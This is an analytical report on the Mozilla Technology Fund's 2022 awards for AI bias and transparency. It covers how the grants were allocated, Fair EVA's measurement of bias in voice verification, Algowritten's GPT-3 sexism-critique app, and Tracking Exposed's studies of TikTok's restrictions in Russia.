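# The Mozilla Technology Fund's 2022 awards for bias and transparency in AI

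## The fund, its first call and the five awards

The Mozilla Technology Fund is a grant programme of the Mozilla Foundation, a US charity. It supports open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change. The Foundation owns the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox browser and provides most of the Foundation's income. Mozilla put the Foundation's 2021 revenue at $30.2 million, including $20 million from the Corporation.

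The Foundation opened the fund on 7 October 2021. It sets a new theme each year and brings that year's winners together as a cohort that works in parallel for twelve months and shares mentors. The first theme was bias and transparency in AI, and the Foundation chose five projects and paid them a total of $233,390.

### What the fund took over from MOSS

Mozilla had been funding open-source projects since 2015 through the Mozilla Open Source Support awards (MOSS). *What is the Mozilla Technology Fund?* (Jayasuriya, 2024) reports that MOSS gave more than $7.8 million to over 140 projects between 2015 and 2020. Mehan Jayasuriya, who wrote much of Mozilla's later account of the fund, was the senior program officer who ran the 2022 cohort. For MOSS, the Mozilla Corporation provided the money and broad strategy, and the Mozilla Foundation contributed its experience in grantmaking and mentoring.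 Many software funders pay mainly for new features, but MOSS would also pay for upkeep, such as cleaning up old code or making it easier for new contributors to join.

Mozilla put MOSS on indefinite hiatus when it restructured in 2020, and began evaluating the programme at the end of that year. *Executive Summary* (Jayasuriya and Gonzalez, 2022), written with the outside evaluator Simply Secure, was friendly about the work but criticised the structure fairly bluntly. MOSS had become three programmes under one name, each with its own criteria and committee: one for software that Mozilla relied on, one for projects that advanced its mission, and one for security audits. The first drew too few applications to spend its budget. The mission track did better, but its choices had been "largely opportunistic, rather than intentional". Awardees did not feel part of any community and had little idea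 what else MOSS was funding. The evaluators wanted something simpler and more specific, and suggested MOSS's COVID-19 fund as a model because it had set out to solve one definite problem.

The Technology Fund's design addresses the MOSS evaluation almost point by point. The fund has a single track and considers only projects that fit a yearly theme. Its awardees meet online every month, and Mozilla tries to bring each cohort together in person at least once. Mozilla kept MOSS's requirement for open licences, its preference for existing projects, and its hope that a grant would leave a project sturdier than before. Mozilla published the evaluation three months after it launched the fund, but Jayasuriya worked on both and says the evaluation's lessons shaped the fund's design.

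A second review also informed the fund. In November 2020 the Foundation paused most of its fellowships and awards and commissioned Simply Secure to review five years of them. According to Mozilla's *Reflecting on the Past, Building for the Future*, the review took nearly a year and found weaknesses in strategy, data collection, operations and participants' experience.

The new fund began with a pool of $300,000, less than a sixth of MOSS's annual budget of roughly $2 million.

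### The call of October 2021

Mozilla justified the theme by pointing to secrecy around AI. In *2022 Funding Theme*, Jayasuriya wrote that many of the large AI systems people deal with every day are "opaque by design": users cannot tell how a company built a system, what data it used or what it trained the system to do, which hinders oversight and regulation. Mozilla wanted to equip "watchdogs", meaning people who examine AI systems and their makers in the public interest, such as technologists and journalists. When it launched the awards, Mozilla (2021) suggested two tools they might use: one that shows how a consumer AI system reaches its decisions, and one that finds bias in public datasets.

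Mozilla's call did not define bias, so applicants had to decide for themselves what counted as an instance. The text, which Ogar (2021) reproduced for a listings site in *Mozilla Technology Fund Bias and Transparency in AI Awards 2021*, distinguished "systemic bias" from bias in training data, the examples from which a system learns. It also listed economic opportunity, social interaction, education and banking as areas where bias harms people. Among the winners, Fair EVA looked for voice systems that work worse for some groups than for others, while Algowritten looked for text that demeans women, so a system could pass either test and fail the other.

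Mozilla was more specific about transparency. In a passage carried by the listings site Opportunities for Africans, it said it hoped projects would improve the "explainability, interpretability and predictability" of what AI systems produce. Roughly, that means people should be able to get reasons for an output, follow how the system arrived at it, and foresee what it will do next. Developers can build these qualities into a system, but a journalist with no access to the code mostly can't and has to work from its inputs and outputs.

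Mozilla's examples in the call included both components that developers could use to tell users more about their own products and tools for exposing how consumer products work. All three of the projects that dealt mainly with transparency (the TikTok Observatory, MAKHNO and TheirTok) monitored platforms from outside, and none of the five awards went to a component for voluntary disclosure. The awards fit the talk of watchdogs better than the talk of explainability.

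Anyone could apply, from any country and with or without an institutional affiliation, except where the law forbade it. Mozilla said it was especially interested in applicants from the Global South, people of colour, women, transgender and non-binary people, and migrant communities, among others. Applicants needed a product or working prototype, a core team already in place, and a willingness to publish under an open-source licence. Mozilla excluded policy and research projects but welcomed software that grew out of research, such as a tool that let other people apply a statistical measure of bias. Applications closed at noon Eastern Time on 4 November 2021, four weeks after the launch, and Mozilla promised an answer within eight weeks. Winners would have twelve months to finish their projects, with access to Mozilla's staff and fellows.

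A committee of experts had the final say. Mozilla later listed its four members:

- Stefan Baack, a research and data analyst at the Mozilla Foundation
- Becca Ricks, a senior researcher at the Mozilla Foundation
- Johann Diedrick, an artist who had held one of Mozilla's Creative Media Awards
- Deb Raji, of the University of California, Berkeley

Raji was also a Mozilla fellow, according to the launch statement, so every member of the committee had some tie to Mozilla.

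### The five projects

Mozilla announced the winners early in 2022 and described them as teams from Africa, Asia and Europe. The table gives the awardees and locations from Mozilla's later list.

| Project | Team | Country | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair EVA | Wiebke Toussaint | South Africa | Test whether software that recognises people by voice works equally well for everyone |
| Algowritten | Naromass | United Kingdom | Find sexism in written text, including text that AI produces |
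| TikTok Observatory | Tracking Exposed | Netherlands | Uncover political censorship on TikTok |
| MAKHNO | Hermes Center, Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), Tracking Exposed | Italy and other locations | Monitor which content social media platforms take down |
| TheirTok | Tomo Kihara | Japan and Netherlands | Show what TikTok recommends to different kinds of user |

This list differs from the original announcement on the fourth award announced, which Mozilla named there as TheirTube, a site that showed visitors what YouTube recommends to people with different interests. Kihara, who designs such projects, had launched TheirTube in July 2020 and planned to extend it to other languages. Because the code was open, others did so before Kihara. The Dutch public broadcaster NOS, for example, adapted it to study recommendations around a Dutch election and improved part of the code.

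That left Kihara unsure what to do next. According to Mozilla's profile of the project, Kihara then learned from the team behind the TikTok Observatory that TikTok's recommendations were more influential than YouTube's and harder to examine. Kihara decided to build a TikTok version of TheirTube, called TheirTok, which replaces TheirTube in Mozilla's later lists, including *Previous Awards*. MOSS had lacked this kind of exchange between awardees. The change also meant that two of the five projects now had TikTok as their main subject.

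### Where the $233,390 went

At the launch, Mozilla spoke of $300,000 in awards of up to $50,000 each, enough for six projects at the full amount. *Overall MTF Impact Statistics* (Jayasuriya, 2024) reports that it funded five, for a total of $233,390. The remaining $66,610 would have covered a sixth project in full. Jayasuriya gives no reason for the gap.

The average award was $46,678, well below the average of about $70,000 that Mozilla quoted for MOSS projects, although MOSS's own totals ($7.8 million over 140 projects) suggest an average nearer $56,000. Awards were capped at $50,000, so no team can have received less than $33,390, the amount left for the fifth team if the other four had each received the maximum.

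Mozilla's tax filings narrow this further. US charities file an annual return that anyone may inspect, and in Mozilla Foundation's *Form 990* (2022), which covers 2021, the schedule of foreign grants has three entries for the Mozilla Technology Fund:

| Recipients | Amount |
|---|---|
| One organisation | $43,850 |
| One organisation | $39,540 |
| Three individuals, together | $150,000 |
| Total | $233,390 |

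The sum matches Jayasuriya's figure to the dollar. Three awards were at the $50,000 maximum, because three people shared $150,000 and none could receive more than $50,000. The smallest award was $39,540.

The amounts are harder to match to projects because Mozilla left the recipients' names out of the schedule. Mozilla has published a figure for one project, the TikTok Observatory, which received $50,000 according to Jayasuriya (2024) in *Impact Story*. Tracking Exposed (2023) acknowledged the fund as the Observatory's first grantor but gave no amount. If the $50,000 is exact, the Observatory's award must be one of the three Mozilla paid to individuals, even though Mozilla lists an organisation as the awardee.

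No public source gives the amount each of the other four projects received, so what follows is a reasonable guess. Mozilla lists Toussaint and Kihara as awardees in their own names, so they are the most likely recipients of the remaining two $50,000 awards. Naromass and the MAKHNO partners would then have received $43,850 and $39,540, though it is unclear from the return which amount went to which. This inference is uncertain because the Observatory's listed awardee and payee evidently differed. In later rounds, Mozilla gave every project [a flat $50,000](#).

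 The 2023 and 2024 awards were all of that size, according to Jayasuriya (2024), in *What’s Ahead*.

### Mozilla's own circle

At least three of the five projects had been in Mozilla programmes before. Algowritten and Fair EVA both grew out of a volunteer working group on trustworthy AI attached to MozFest, Mozilla's festival for people who work on technology and society. The group, which was for developers, had over 400 members around the time of the awards. Algowritten was in its pilot cohort and Fair EVA in its second. When Mozilla celebrated the two awards, it wrote that since 2020 the organisers had "sought paths" for the group's projects "across other programming at the Mozilla Foundation". Kihara had held a Creative Media Award in 2020 for the original TheirTube, and Diedrick, who sat on the selection committee, had held an award under the same scheme.

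The remaining two projects both involved Tracking Exposed, a European non-profit that investigates the algorithms of large platforms. It ran the TikTok Observatory alone and was one of three partners in MAKHNO. Mozilla was taking more of a chance here. Jayasuriya calls the Observatory a "risky bet" that no other funder had yet made.

Jayasuriya explains that Mozilla chose bias and transparency as the fund's first theme to use and strengthen its network of practitioners and experts who could advise technical projects on AI. The Foundation had built this network by 2022 through earlier grants and fellowships. *Our Theory of Change* (Jayasuriya, 2024) lists the ability of Mozilla's fellows, staff and partners to mentor a cohort among the criteria for choosing a theme in every round.

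This is a good reason to draw mentors from the network but a weaker one to draw winners from it, and Mozilla does not use it to justify the winners. One innocent explanation is that the call required a prototype, and a working group set up to nurture prototypes will produce applicants who have them. Jayasuriya's statistics don't show whether insiders did better than their numbers would predict, because they omit both how many people applied and how many of those had Mozilla connections. The evaluators of MOSS had found that 82% of its awardees had no other known contact with Mozilla's programmes, and had counted this as a strength because it brought Mozilla into fields it would not otherwise reach. In the fund's first cohort, the share was at most two in five. Five projects are too few to make much of a percentage, but Mozilla does seem to have given up some reach to gain the community that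 MOSS had lacked.

Jayasuriya reports that the "vast majority" of applications came from North America and Western Europe, and the locations of the winning teams reflected this. Jayasuriya suspects the theme was the reason, since AI may not have seemed a pressing topic in some parts of the world in 2021. The entry conditions may have mattered too, since a team with a working prototype and four weeks to spare is easier to find where money for technology is already plentiful.

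Jayasuriya's remark applies to Europe but not to North America, where none of the five teams was based. It fits Europe better than Mozilla's list of countries suggests. The list places Fair EVA in South Africa and TheirTok partly in Japan, but the Mozilla Foundation recorded all five grants, including those to the three individuals, under Europe in its tax return.

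## Bias: testing voice recognition and machine-written stories

Of the two projects on bias, Fair EVA compared error rates between groups of speakers, while Algowritten looked for sexist content in stories.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Your Voice*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Fair EVA's leader, Wiebke Toussaint, who now publishes as Wiebke Hutiri. Hutiri makes much the same distinction, worrying about unequal performance in systems that predict something, such as who is speaking, and about stereotyping in systems that generate text or speech.

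Hutiri also separates bias from discrimination. In the Mozilla Foundation's profile of Fair EVA, she describes bias as "disparate technology performance for different users", which is largely unintended, and discrimination as an intentional act of prejudice. The distinction is hard to maintain, and a paper she wrote that year with two colleagues calls discrimination an often unintended consequence of bias. But it lets researchers measure bias without accusing anyone. It also allows for harms unrelated to error rates. The profile mentions US prisons that analyse the voices on inmates' calls, where a more accurate system would only make the surveillance more effective.

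### Two ways to get a voice wrong

Speaker verification checks whether a person is who they claim to be. The user first enrols by giving the system a recording, and a neural network turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the voice. When someone later claims to be that user, the network turns their recording into an embedding too, and the system scores how similar the two embeddings are. It accepts the claim only if the score is above a set threshold.

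The system can therefore fail by rejecting the right person (a false rejection) or by accepting an impostor (a false acceptance). A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but turns away more legitimate users. A false acceptance may let a thief into a bank account. The bank BBVA lets Mexican pensioners prove by voice that they are still alive, and a pensioner whom the system falsely rejects might have to travel to a distant branch. Hutiri told Hendrix that she knew of no case where this had happened.

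She objects to figures like "98% accuracy" because customers can't tell which of the two errors the vendor means. In an invented test with 980 attempts by impostors and 20 by real account holders, a system that rejected everyone would be useless but still 98% accurate.

Researchers often combine the two errors into a single detection cost. Hutiri and Ding (2022), in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition*, took their formula from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology:

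```
C(θ) = C_FN × P_target × P_FN(θ) + C_FP × (1 − P_target) × P_FP(θ)
```

Here θ is the threshold, and P_FN and P_FP are the rates of false rejection and false acceptance at that threshold. C_FN and C_FP are the costs of each such error, and P_target is the assumed share of attempts that come from the right person. The study set both costs to 1 and P_target to 0.05, so the detection cost is 0.05 times the false rejection rate plus 0.95 times the false acceptance rate. This means assuming that nineteen in twenty attempts come from impostors, which is unrealistic for calls to a bank.

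To compare groups, Hutiri and Ding find the threshold that gives the lowest cost for all speakers together, then divide each group's cost at that threshold by the overall cost:

```
subgroup bias = C(θ) for the group ÷ C(θ) for everyone
```

A result above 1 means that the system serves the group worse than average. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | False rejections | False acceptances | Cost | Subgroup bias |
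|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10% | 1% | 0.0145 | 1.00 |
| Group A | 10% | 2% | 0.0240 | 1.66 |
| Group B | 20% | 1% | 0.0195 | 1.34 |
| Group C | 29% | 0% | 0.0145 | 1.00 |

Group A has twice the average rate of false acceptances, and group B has twice the average rate of false rejections. Group A scores worse because false acceptances carry more weight. The system wrongly rejects members of group C nearly three times as often as average but never accepts an impostor in that group. These two effects cancel exactly, so the system counts as unbiased towards group C by the study's definition. Hutiri and Ding also report the two error rates separately, and anyone who uses the ratio should do the same.

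### What the study of VoxCeleb found

Hutiri and Ding tested two models that the organisers of a speaker recognition competition had released as baselines. Both use a ResNet-34, a 34-layer neural network. The larger model has 8 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training), while the smaller has 1.4 million and runs faster. Both were trained on VoxCeleb2, which contains about a million YouTube clips of 5,994 celebrities. The speakers were 61% male and 29% American.

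The test recordings came from VoxCeleb1, which covers 1,251 other celebrities. Its hardest test set compares speakers only with others of the same gender and nationality. These are some of the larger model's results on that set:

| Group | Speakers | Subgroup bias |
|---|---|---|
| US men | 431 | 0.84 |
| US women | 368 | 0.92 |
| UK men | 127 | 0.95 |
| UK women | 88 | 1.46 |
| Indian men | 15 | 1.22 |
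| Indian women | 11 | 2.58 |
| Norwegian men | 13 | 2.57 |
| Norwegian women | 7 | 1.47 |

The gap between British men and women is probably the most reliable result, because both groups are fairly large. The figures for Indian women and Norwegian men are more extreme but are based on 11 and 13 people. Hutiri and Ding conclude that women and people from outside the US fare worst. This is a fair summary, but Norwegian men did much worse than Norwegian women, and the five Irish women scored 0.71, which is better than average, although they describe US women as the only female group to beat the average. Shrinking the model had no consistent effect on bias, which was lower in the larger model for seven groups and in the smaller one for ten.

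Much of the gap seems to come from using one threshold for everybody. British women had 7.9 times the false acceptance rate of US men but only 0.62 times the false rejection rate. This would be expected if the model generally gives British women high similarity scores, making a threshold suited to Americans too lenient for them. On average, the cost at the common threshold was 37% higher than at each group's own best threshold for women's groups, and 9% higher for men's. Separate thresholds would help, but a caller's group is usually unknown, and finding it out could intrude on the caller's privacy.

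Indian women's false acceptance rate appears to be 13 times that of US men, not 13 times the average, as the study states. The study's tables give US men a ratio of exactly 1 for both errors. If the baseline were the average, US men's cost would be average too, but it is 0.84 of the average. The ratios do fit the costs if the baseline is US men. The costs imply that the model accepted about 1.4% of impostors posing as Indian women and 0.1% of those posing as US men.

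The study covered public baseline models, not commercial products. Its nationality labels came from Wikipedia and are a crude proxy for accent. The study is the strongest evidence for Fair EVA's case, but Mozilla's award did not pay for it. The European Union funded part of it.

### What the award paid for

Hutiri had built a prototype bias detector during her doctoral research at Delft University of Technology. She started Fair EVA at the end of 2020 to make it a tool that other developers could use, but found that many of them didn't know what speaker recognition was. She told Hendrix that developers said they wanted to test for bias, "If you could show us that it existed". The project therefore turned to studying the field's datasets and explaining the technology to the public.

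Fair EVA did still produce the tool, a Python library called *Bias Tests for Voice Technologies (bt4vt)*. A developer gives it a file of similarity scores from a verification model, details of the speakers, and a list of the groups to compare. The library divides each group's error measures by the average and saves the ratios. It can only find a bias if the developer's test recordings are varied enough to reveal it, so the project's work on datasets is relevant to the tool.

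*Benchmark Dataset Dynamics, Bias and Privacy Challenges in Voice Biometrics Research* (Rusti, Pnacek(ova) and colleagues, 2023) reports the audit of datasets, which searched ten years of papers from Interspeech, a leading speech conference. Mozilla announced that the audit covered over 700 papers, but the team found 696 and analysed 671. In 2020 and 2021, VoxCeleb1 made up more than half of all dataset use for evaluation. In 2020, 13% of the papers relied entirely on a subset of 40 speakers, mostly American men, whose names begin with E.

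VoxCeleb became popular partly because it was free. Older collections required a licence or a subscription, which cost universities $3,850. VoxCeleb's makers built it automatically, using software that downloaded videos of celebrities and used face recognition to confirm who was speaking. If face recognition failed on someone, that person's voice was left out too, so biases in face recognition could pass into voice recognition. The makers did not ask the speakers for consent.

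When it announced these results in May 2023, the Mozilla Foundation warned that "dangerously few datasets" go into training voice recognition. The audit counted 185 families of training datasets, and its evidence of too few datasets is stronger for testing than for training. Narrow testing is arguably the worse problem, since it can leave a bias undetected, whatever its source.

Fair EVA wrote guidelines for building better test sets, because no single set could cover every use. In *Design Guidelines for Inclusive Speaker Verification Evaluation Datasets*, Hutiri, Gorce and Ding (2022) looked at how researchers pair recordings. In VoxCeleb1's "hard" test set, between 8.5% and 17% of same-speaker pairs, depending on the speaker's nationality, took both recordings from the same video, which makes the match trivial. The team built a new test set without such pairs and with the same number of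 pairs for each speaker. With false acceptances held at 1%, false rejections rose from 5% to 15%.

They also found that small tests are unreliable. With 50 pairs per speaker, reshuffling the pairs could raise the error score for Canadian speakers by 30%. Under the guidelines, each speaker should have at least 500 different-speaker pairs, with the number and difficulty of pairs equal for everyone. The pairs should also resemble real use. On a shared home device, for instance, the most likely impostor is a relative with a similar voice.

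The team also made an explainer video, *Rethinking Voice in the Age of AI*. Mozilla's profile described two other plans, a database of companies that sell or use voice identification and a call for people to donate the recordings that Google Assistant had kept of them. Neither appears among the results that Mozilla announced in 2023. Hutiri had said that just tracing the vendors was "already challenging".

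### Fair EVA after the award

The library's most substantial later use was in research by its makers. In *As Biased as You Measure* (2024), Hutiri, Patel and colleagues used it to investigate why studies of voice bias contradict each other. One team had used the same data as the 2022 study but found the opposite, that models performed better for women than for men and for British speakers than for Americans.

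Many studies subtract one group's error rate from another's, which can hide bias when the rates are tiny because the differences are tiny too. Hutiri and colleagues set a system to accept 0.1% of impostors on average and found that it accepted 0.5% of those posing as Indian men, a difference of 0.4 percentage points. The system scored about 0.99 on a popular measure based on such differences, where 1 means no bias. But an attacker who tried once a minute would need about 17 hours on average to break into a typical user's device and less than three and a half to break into an Indian man's. The team recommends using ratios instead, as bt4vt does.

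The 2024 results also weaken the case that the models are simply worse at recognizing women. The team measured the error rate at the point where false acceptances and false rejections are equal, which in effect gives each group its own threshold. The larger model's error rate was then 3.6% for men and 3.8% for women, which fits the earlier evidence that the common threshold causes much of the gender gap. Differences between nationalities within each gender were much bigger. For example, the error rate was 10.6% for German women and 2.8% for Australian women.

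Fair EVA still offers version 1.0.1 of the library for installation. DepScope, an automated index of software packages, lists the last *bt4vt* release as 24 January 2023 and shows about four downloads a week. The planned plotting tools and dataset generators remain on the to-do list. The library's built-in example uses the VoxCeleb dataset. Hutiri and colleagues now advise against using VoxCeleb, which they say its creators have since retracted.

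Hutiri joined Sony AI in Switzerland and began studying generated speech, which raises questions closer to Algowritten's. She suspects that voice cloning may reverse the pattern of risk, because it should work best for the groups with the most recordings, though in 2023 she had not yet tested this. Cloning has since become a central worry for the field. In *Trustworthy voice biometrics in the age of generative AI*, Todisco (2026) warns that current systems can imitate a speaker convincingly from limited data and fool speaker verification. Research on bias has also grown. Hutiri found nobody else studying it in voice biometrics when she began, but by 2026 there was enough research for *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) to provide a comprehensive survey of fairness across speech AI.

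### Algowritten's stories and their critic

Algowritten began in 2020, when a volunteer group led by David Jackson and Marsha Courneya of Manchester Metropolitan University started writing fiction with GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI. *Unreliable Narrator* (Jackson and Courneya, 2023) describes how the group met every fortnight to discuss the stories and wrote comments in the margins. Visitors to the 2021 MozFest then added their own comments. Toby Heys, the project's third creator, also assembled artists and scientists as reviewers.

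The readers found many problems in the stories. According to the Mozilla Foundation's profile, some assumed that only men could be engineers, and others defined women by their relationships with men. In one experiment, Jackson fed GPT-3 the opening of a chapter from *Babel-17*, a science fiction novel by Samuel Delany with a queer protagonist. The model added Delany as a character and soon put him and the protagonist in a heterosexual romance.

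Another story put a woman in danger from a murderous man, which is sexist but also common in human thrillers. Jackson and Courneya saw that readers therefore couldn't tell whether they were criticising the model or the genre. The group had no human stories written to the same prompts for comparison. *Experimental Narratives* (Beguš, 2023) collected such stories by giving identical prompts to crowdworkers, who wrote 250 stories, and to two later OpenAI models, which produced 80. Algowritten's readers were probably right about the basic pattern, at least. *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories* (Lucy and Bamman, 2021) measured word use and found that GPT-3 linked female characters more often with family and appearance and described them as less powerful than male ones.

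Mozilla's award paid for the next step, an app called Stepford that used GPT-3 to criticise short passages of fiction by machines and by people. The app flagged a line as sexist and gave a reason, and users rated on a scale how far they agreed. Mozilla writes in its profile that the team "specially trains" GPT-3 for this, but Jackson and Courneya describe a simpler method, a long prompt that steers the model without changing what it has learned. The prompt included an overview of sexist language and examples of how to respond.

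The team made Stepford opinionated on purpose. A plain "This paragraph is biased" might become "Wow! The man in this story is treating women like objects." Courneya found that people had more to discuss when the AI had a humanlike character.

Neither the paper nor Mozilla's profile gives an accuracy figure for Stepford. The closest thing to a test was a closed session in which eight people, working in pairs, disagreed with many of the app's choices and comments. Like a voice system, Stepford can make two kinds of error. It can flag a line that isn't sexist or miss one that is. Even a full set of the participants' ratings would have revealed only the first kind, because they rated lines that Stepford had already flagged.

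Reclaimed insults show why the false alarms matter. When Jackson and Courneya demonstrated the app at the University of Michigan in September 2022, several people in the audience pointed out that writers and artists sometimes reclaim sexist language. Jackson and Courneya give the example of "bitch", which women musicians have reclaimed. The same line can be an attack or a reclamation depending on who wrote it, and readers often can't tell who did from a short passage. Heys thinks it would be very difficult to train an AI on such usage and keep it up to date. Even up-to-date training would not be enough, because the AI would still lack information about the author. Jackson and Courneya concede that their examples treated sexism as either present or absent and assumed a male point of view. A tool built this way would tend to wrongly flag the women and queer writers who reclaim such words more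 often than it flags others, so a tool meant to detect sexism would itself be biased in Fair EVA's sense.

Using GPT-3 to judge text from GPT-3 adds a further risk, because the same training data shapes both the writing and the judgement. Jackson liked the idea of the tool looking back at itself, and a model may recognise a cliché when asked about it even though it would also have written it. But if the training data treats some assumption about women as normal, the model may both write it and fail to flag it, and the session could not detect such omissions. Heys hoped to feed Stepford's judgements back into language models, which could pass the omissions on to them. One way to check for this would be to run Stepford on passages that people had already marked for sexism, some by GPT-3 and some by human authors, and see whether it missed more in GPT-3's.

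Stepford did better as a way to start a conversation. The pairs in the test session differed in how sensitive they were to sexist language, and arguing over the app's results led them to examine their own biases. Some also worried that automatic detection would get authors "cancelled" or sanitise the past. By 2023 Jackson and Courneya were presenting the app mainly as a prompt for reflection in the classroom, and how well the technology worked had become secondary for them.

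Jackson had also imagined a product like Grammarly that would flag sexism instead of grammatical mistakes. The 2023 paper still describes Stepford as a prototype, and OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, so the app would now need a different model. The same prompt might well produce different verdicts on that model, and the team left no accuracy score to compare them with.

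## Transparency: observing TikTok and YouTube from outside

Hutiri and Ding could download the voice models they tested, but nobody outside TikTok could download its recommender system, the software that fills each user's For You feed. The teams behind the TikTok Observatory, MAKHNO and TheirTok had to infer what platforms were doing from what different users saw in different places.

They had little reason to wait for the companies to explain themselves. In 2020 the news site The Intercept published leaked TikTok rules for suppressing videos by people who looked "ugly" or "poor". TikTok called the rules outdated. Marc Faddoul, who led the Observatory, told the Mozilla Foundation that no one had systematically studied whether the practices continued. He thought regulation might take a couple of years and would never replace independent scrutiny.

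TikTok also did not offer researchers an API, a way for outside software to request a platform's data. YouTube and Facebook did, though Faddoul told the Mozilla Foundation that their APIs were limited.

### Blocked, demoted, recommended, or both at once

A video can stay on TikTok but reach almost nobody if it doesn't appear in the For You feed, where most viewing happens. An outside observer therefore has to check both the feed and the creator's page.

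| Treatment | On the creator's page | In the For You feed | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Missing | Missing | Open the page from several countries |
| Demotion (shadow-banning) | Visible | Rare or absent | Record many feeds and look for what never appears |
| Recommendation | Visible | Present | Record the feed |
| Shadow promotion | Missing | Present | Compare the page and the feed from one account |

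Geoblocking, or blocking in one country only, is fairly easy to prove. Demotion is much harder to prove, because nobody can make the feed show a particular video on request. A video's absence from one feed is very weak evidence of demotion, because feeds vary by user, place and time.

Platforms can also change how they restrict content. In 2021 Faddoul found that TikTok's search function blocked some Russian hashtags critical of Vladimir Putin. TikTok later lifted the block, but it may still have been demoting videos with those hashtags, which would be harder to detect.

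The Observatory set out to study demotion, especially of material that the Chinese Communist Party might dislike. Its three studies of Russia were mostly about blocking and where it failed, for which the evidence is stronger than for demotion.

### How the Observatory worked

Tracking Exposed wrote software that opened TikTok in automated browsers and copied the content it returned. To see what TikTok showed users in Russia, the team used Russian virtual private networks (VPNs), which relay a user's traffic through another server, and residential IP addresses, which belong to home internet connections. The team kept the replies from TikTok's servers as evidence.

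Volunteers could also install a browser extension to share what TikTok showed them. The automated accounts let the team control location and behaviour, while the volunteers supplied real people's feeds. But volunteers choose to take part, so their feeds may not be typical.

Both methods relied on a browser, although TikTok is mainly a phone app. Tracking Exposed ran a separate experiment to test whether the browser version was representative of the whole platform.

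### March 2022: the block on foreign videos

Tracking Exposed received the fund's backing on 21 February 2022, three days before Russia invaded Ukraine. On 4 March Russia made spreading "fake" news about its army punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Two days later TikTok announced it was suspending livestreaming and new content in Russia. It did not mention older videos or foreign accounts.

The Observatory had planned to compare what TikTok showed to Ukrainians and Russians, but its software began to fail when searching from Russian addresses. On 7 March, searches in the Latin alphabet for common words such as "music" returned nothing. Search worked again the next day, but only Russian accounts still had videos.

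*TikTok content restriction in Russia* (Romano, Faddoul and colleagues, 2022), published on 15 March, reported that the accounts of the BBC, the United Nations, the ten most-followed TikTokers and TikTok's own main account were all empty when viewed from a Russian address. McDonald's international account was also empty, but its Russian one still worked. TikTok was evidently restricting accounts by country, regardless of what they posted.

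The team also had good evidence that TikTok itself was responsible. TikTok's servers returned the foreign account's basic details with the videos removed, which required a change to TikTok's own application. When an internet provider blocks a service, as Russian providers had done with Facebook, requests fail before the service can respond.

The study's best-known number, that Russians had lost about 95% of the content previously available to them, is much weaker. Romano and colleagues calculated it by subtracting Russia's estimated share of TikTok's users, about 5%, from 100%, rather than by counting videos. This assumes that Russian users post as much on average as other users, and that the block covered every foreign account.

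The figure isn't very sensitive to the first assumption. If Russians posted twice as much per person as other users, the loss would still be about 90%. The figure doesn't depend much on the number of Russian users either. Tracking Exposed's *TikTok blocks 95% of content for users in Russia* put the Russian audience at 55 million, while the news outlet Coda Story gave 29 million for 2021. With roughly a billion users worldwide, the lower number would raise the estimate to 97%.

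A bigger problem is that the estimate counts every video as equally important to Russian viewers. Someone who mostly watched Russian videos would have lost far less than 95% of their usual viewing. A videomaker from St Petersburg told Coda Story, "We still had a Russian TikTok," and said that losing foreign dances and cooking videos had not felt like a huge loss. The estimate is also little help in judging how much war news Russians lost, which was the team's main concern.

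The study also described a "network of coordinated accounts" that was getting around the upload ban to post pro-war videos. One account had posted eight videos, which together had over six million views. The videos showed that the ban was not fully effective, but the evidence of coordination was weaker, and elsewhere in the study the team wrote only of what "appears to be" a network.

### April 2022: who got past the upload ban

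The team next studied what kind of war content was getting through. *The Impact of TikTok Policies on Information Flows During Times of War* (Romano, Kerby and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The team started with a sample of videos, used their hashtags to find related hashtags, and chose the 12 most common. They then collected around 1,000 of the most-viewed videos for each hashtag and checked which ones opened from a Russian address. They also tried to upload videos dozens of times over twenty days, from accounts and addresses inside and outside Russia.

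Tracking Exposed (2022), in *Pro-war content dominates on TikTok in Russia*, announced the results on 13 April. The sample covered 20 February to 5 April:

| War-related videos posted | Pro-war | Anti-war |
|---|---|---|
| Before TikTok announced the ban | 58% | 42% |
| After TikTok announced the ban | 93.5% | 6.5% |

For each anti-war video, there were about 1.4 pro-war videos before the ban and 14 after it. The ratio seems to have risen mostly because anti-war videos disappeared, although Tracking Exposed called the change an explosion of pro-war content. By 23 March, pro-war hashtags were almost as popular as they had been earlier, while anti-war hashtags still saw little activity, according to a Washington Post story reposted in Lead Pakistan's *TikTok created an alternate universe just for Russia*.

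Tracking Exposed also blamed TikTok's faulty ban for pro-war videos outnumbering anti-war ones, but pro-war videos were already more common in the group's sample before the ban. Faddoul later told the Mozilla Foundation that most of the earlier content had opposed the war, which also conflicts with the 42% figure.

The hashtag counts can't show how much of the change came from TikTok's ban and how much from fear of prison under the new law. Opponents of the war had good reason to avoid hashtags that the police could search, and Salvatore Romano, the group's head of research, noticed that several prominent critics stopped posting. The leaky ban probably made things worse. A VICE reporter had found that paid pro-Kremlin influencers were receiving step-by-step instructions for getting around it, and ordinary users were less likely to have that help.

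The team found that uploads finally stopped around 25 March, shortly after TikTok had briefly allowed them again through its web version. Stopping uploads did not restore any balance, because the pro-war videos stayed up and nobody in Russia could post a reply.

### August 2022: shadow promotion

The third study, *Shadow-promotion* (Tracking Exposed, 2022), published on 10 August, found that TikTok was recommending videos it had supposedly blocked. Tracking Exposed coined the term "shadow-promotion" for this. The researchers opened an account's page from Russia, Italy and the United States, then followed the account from a Russian profile and checked the For You feed.

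The researchers followed Sputnik (a Russian state news service), the BBC and the Kyiv football club Dynamo. Videos from all three appeared in the feed even though their pages were empty in Russia. On 25 July, the feed contained a Sputnik video from 17 May. Seitz reported in *‘A way to quietly get around the ban it implemented’* that a BBC video about the invasion appeared within minutes after they followed the broadcaster.

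A few accounts are enough to prove that this could happen, but not to show how often it did. The videos appeared only after the researchers followed an account whose page looked empty, which few Russians had reason to do. "Promotion" is therefore a rather strong word. Jayasuriya goes further in Mozilla's impact story, writing that TikTok appeared to be promoting pro-war content. The researchers found the same treatment for the BBC and a Ukrainian football club, so Russians who followed such accounts could also see foreign news.

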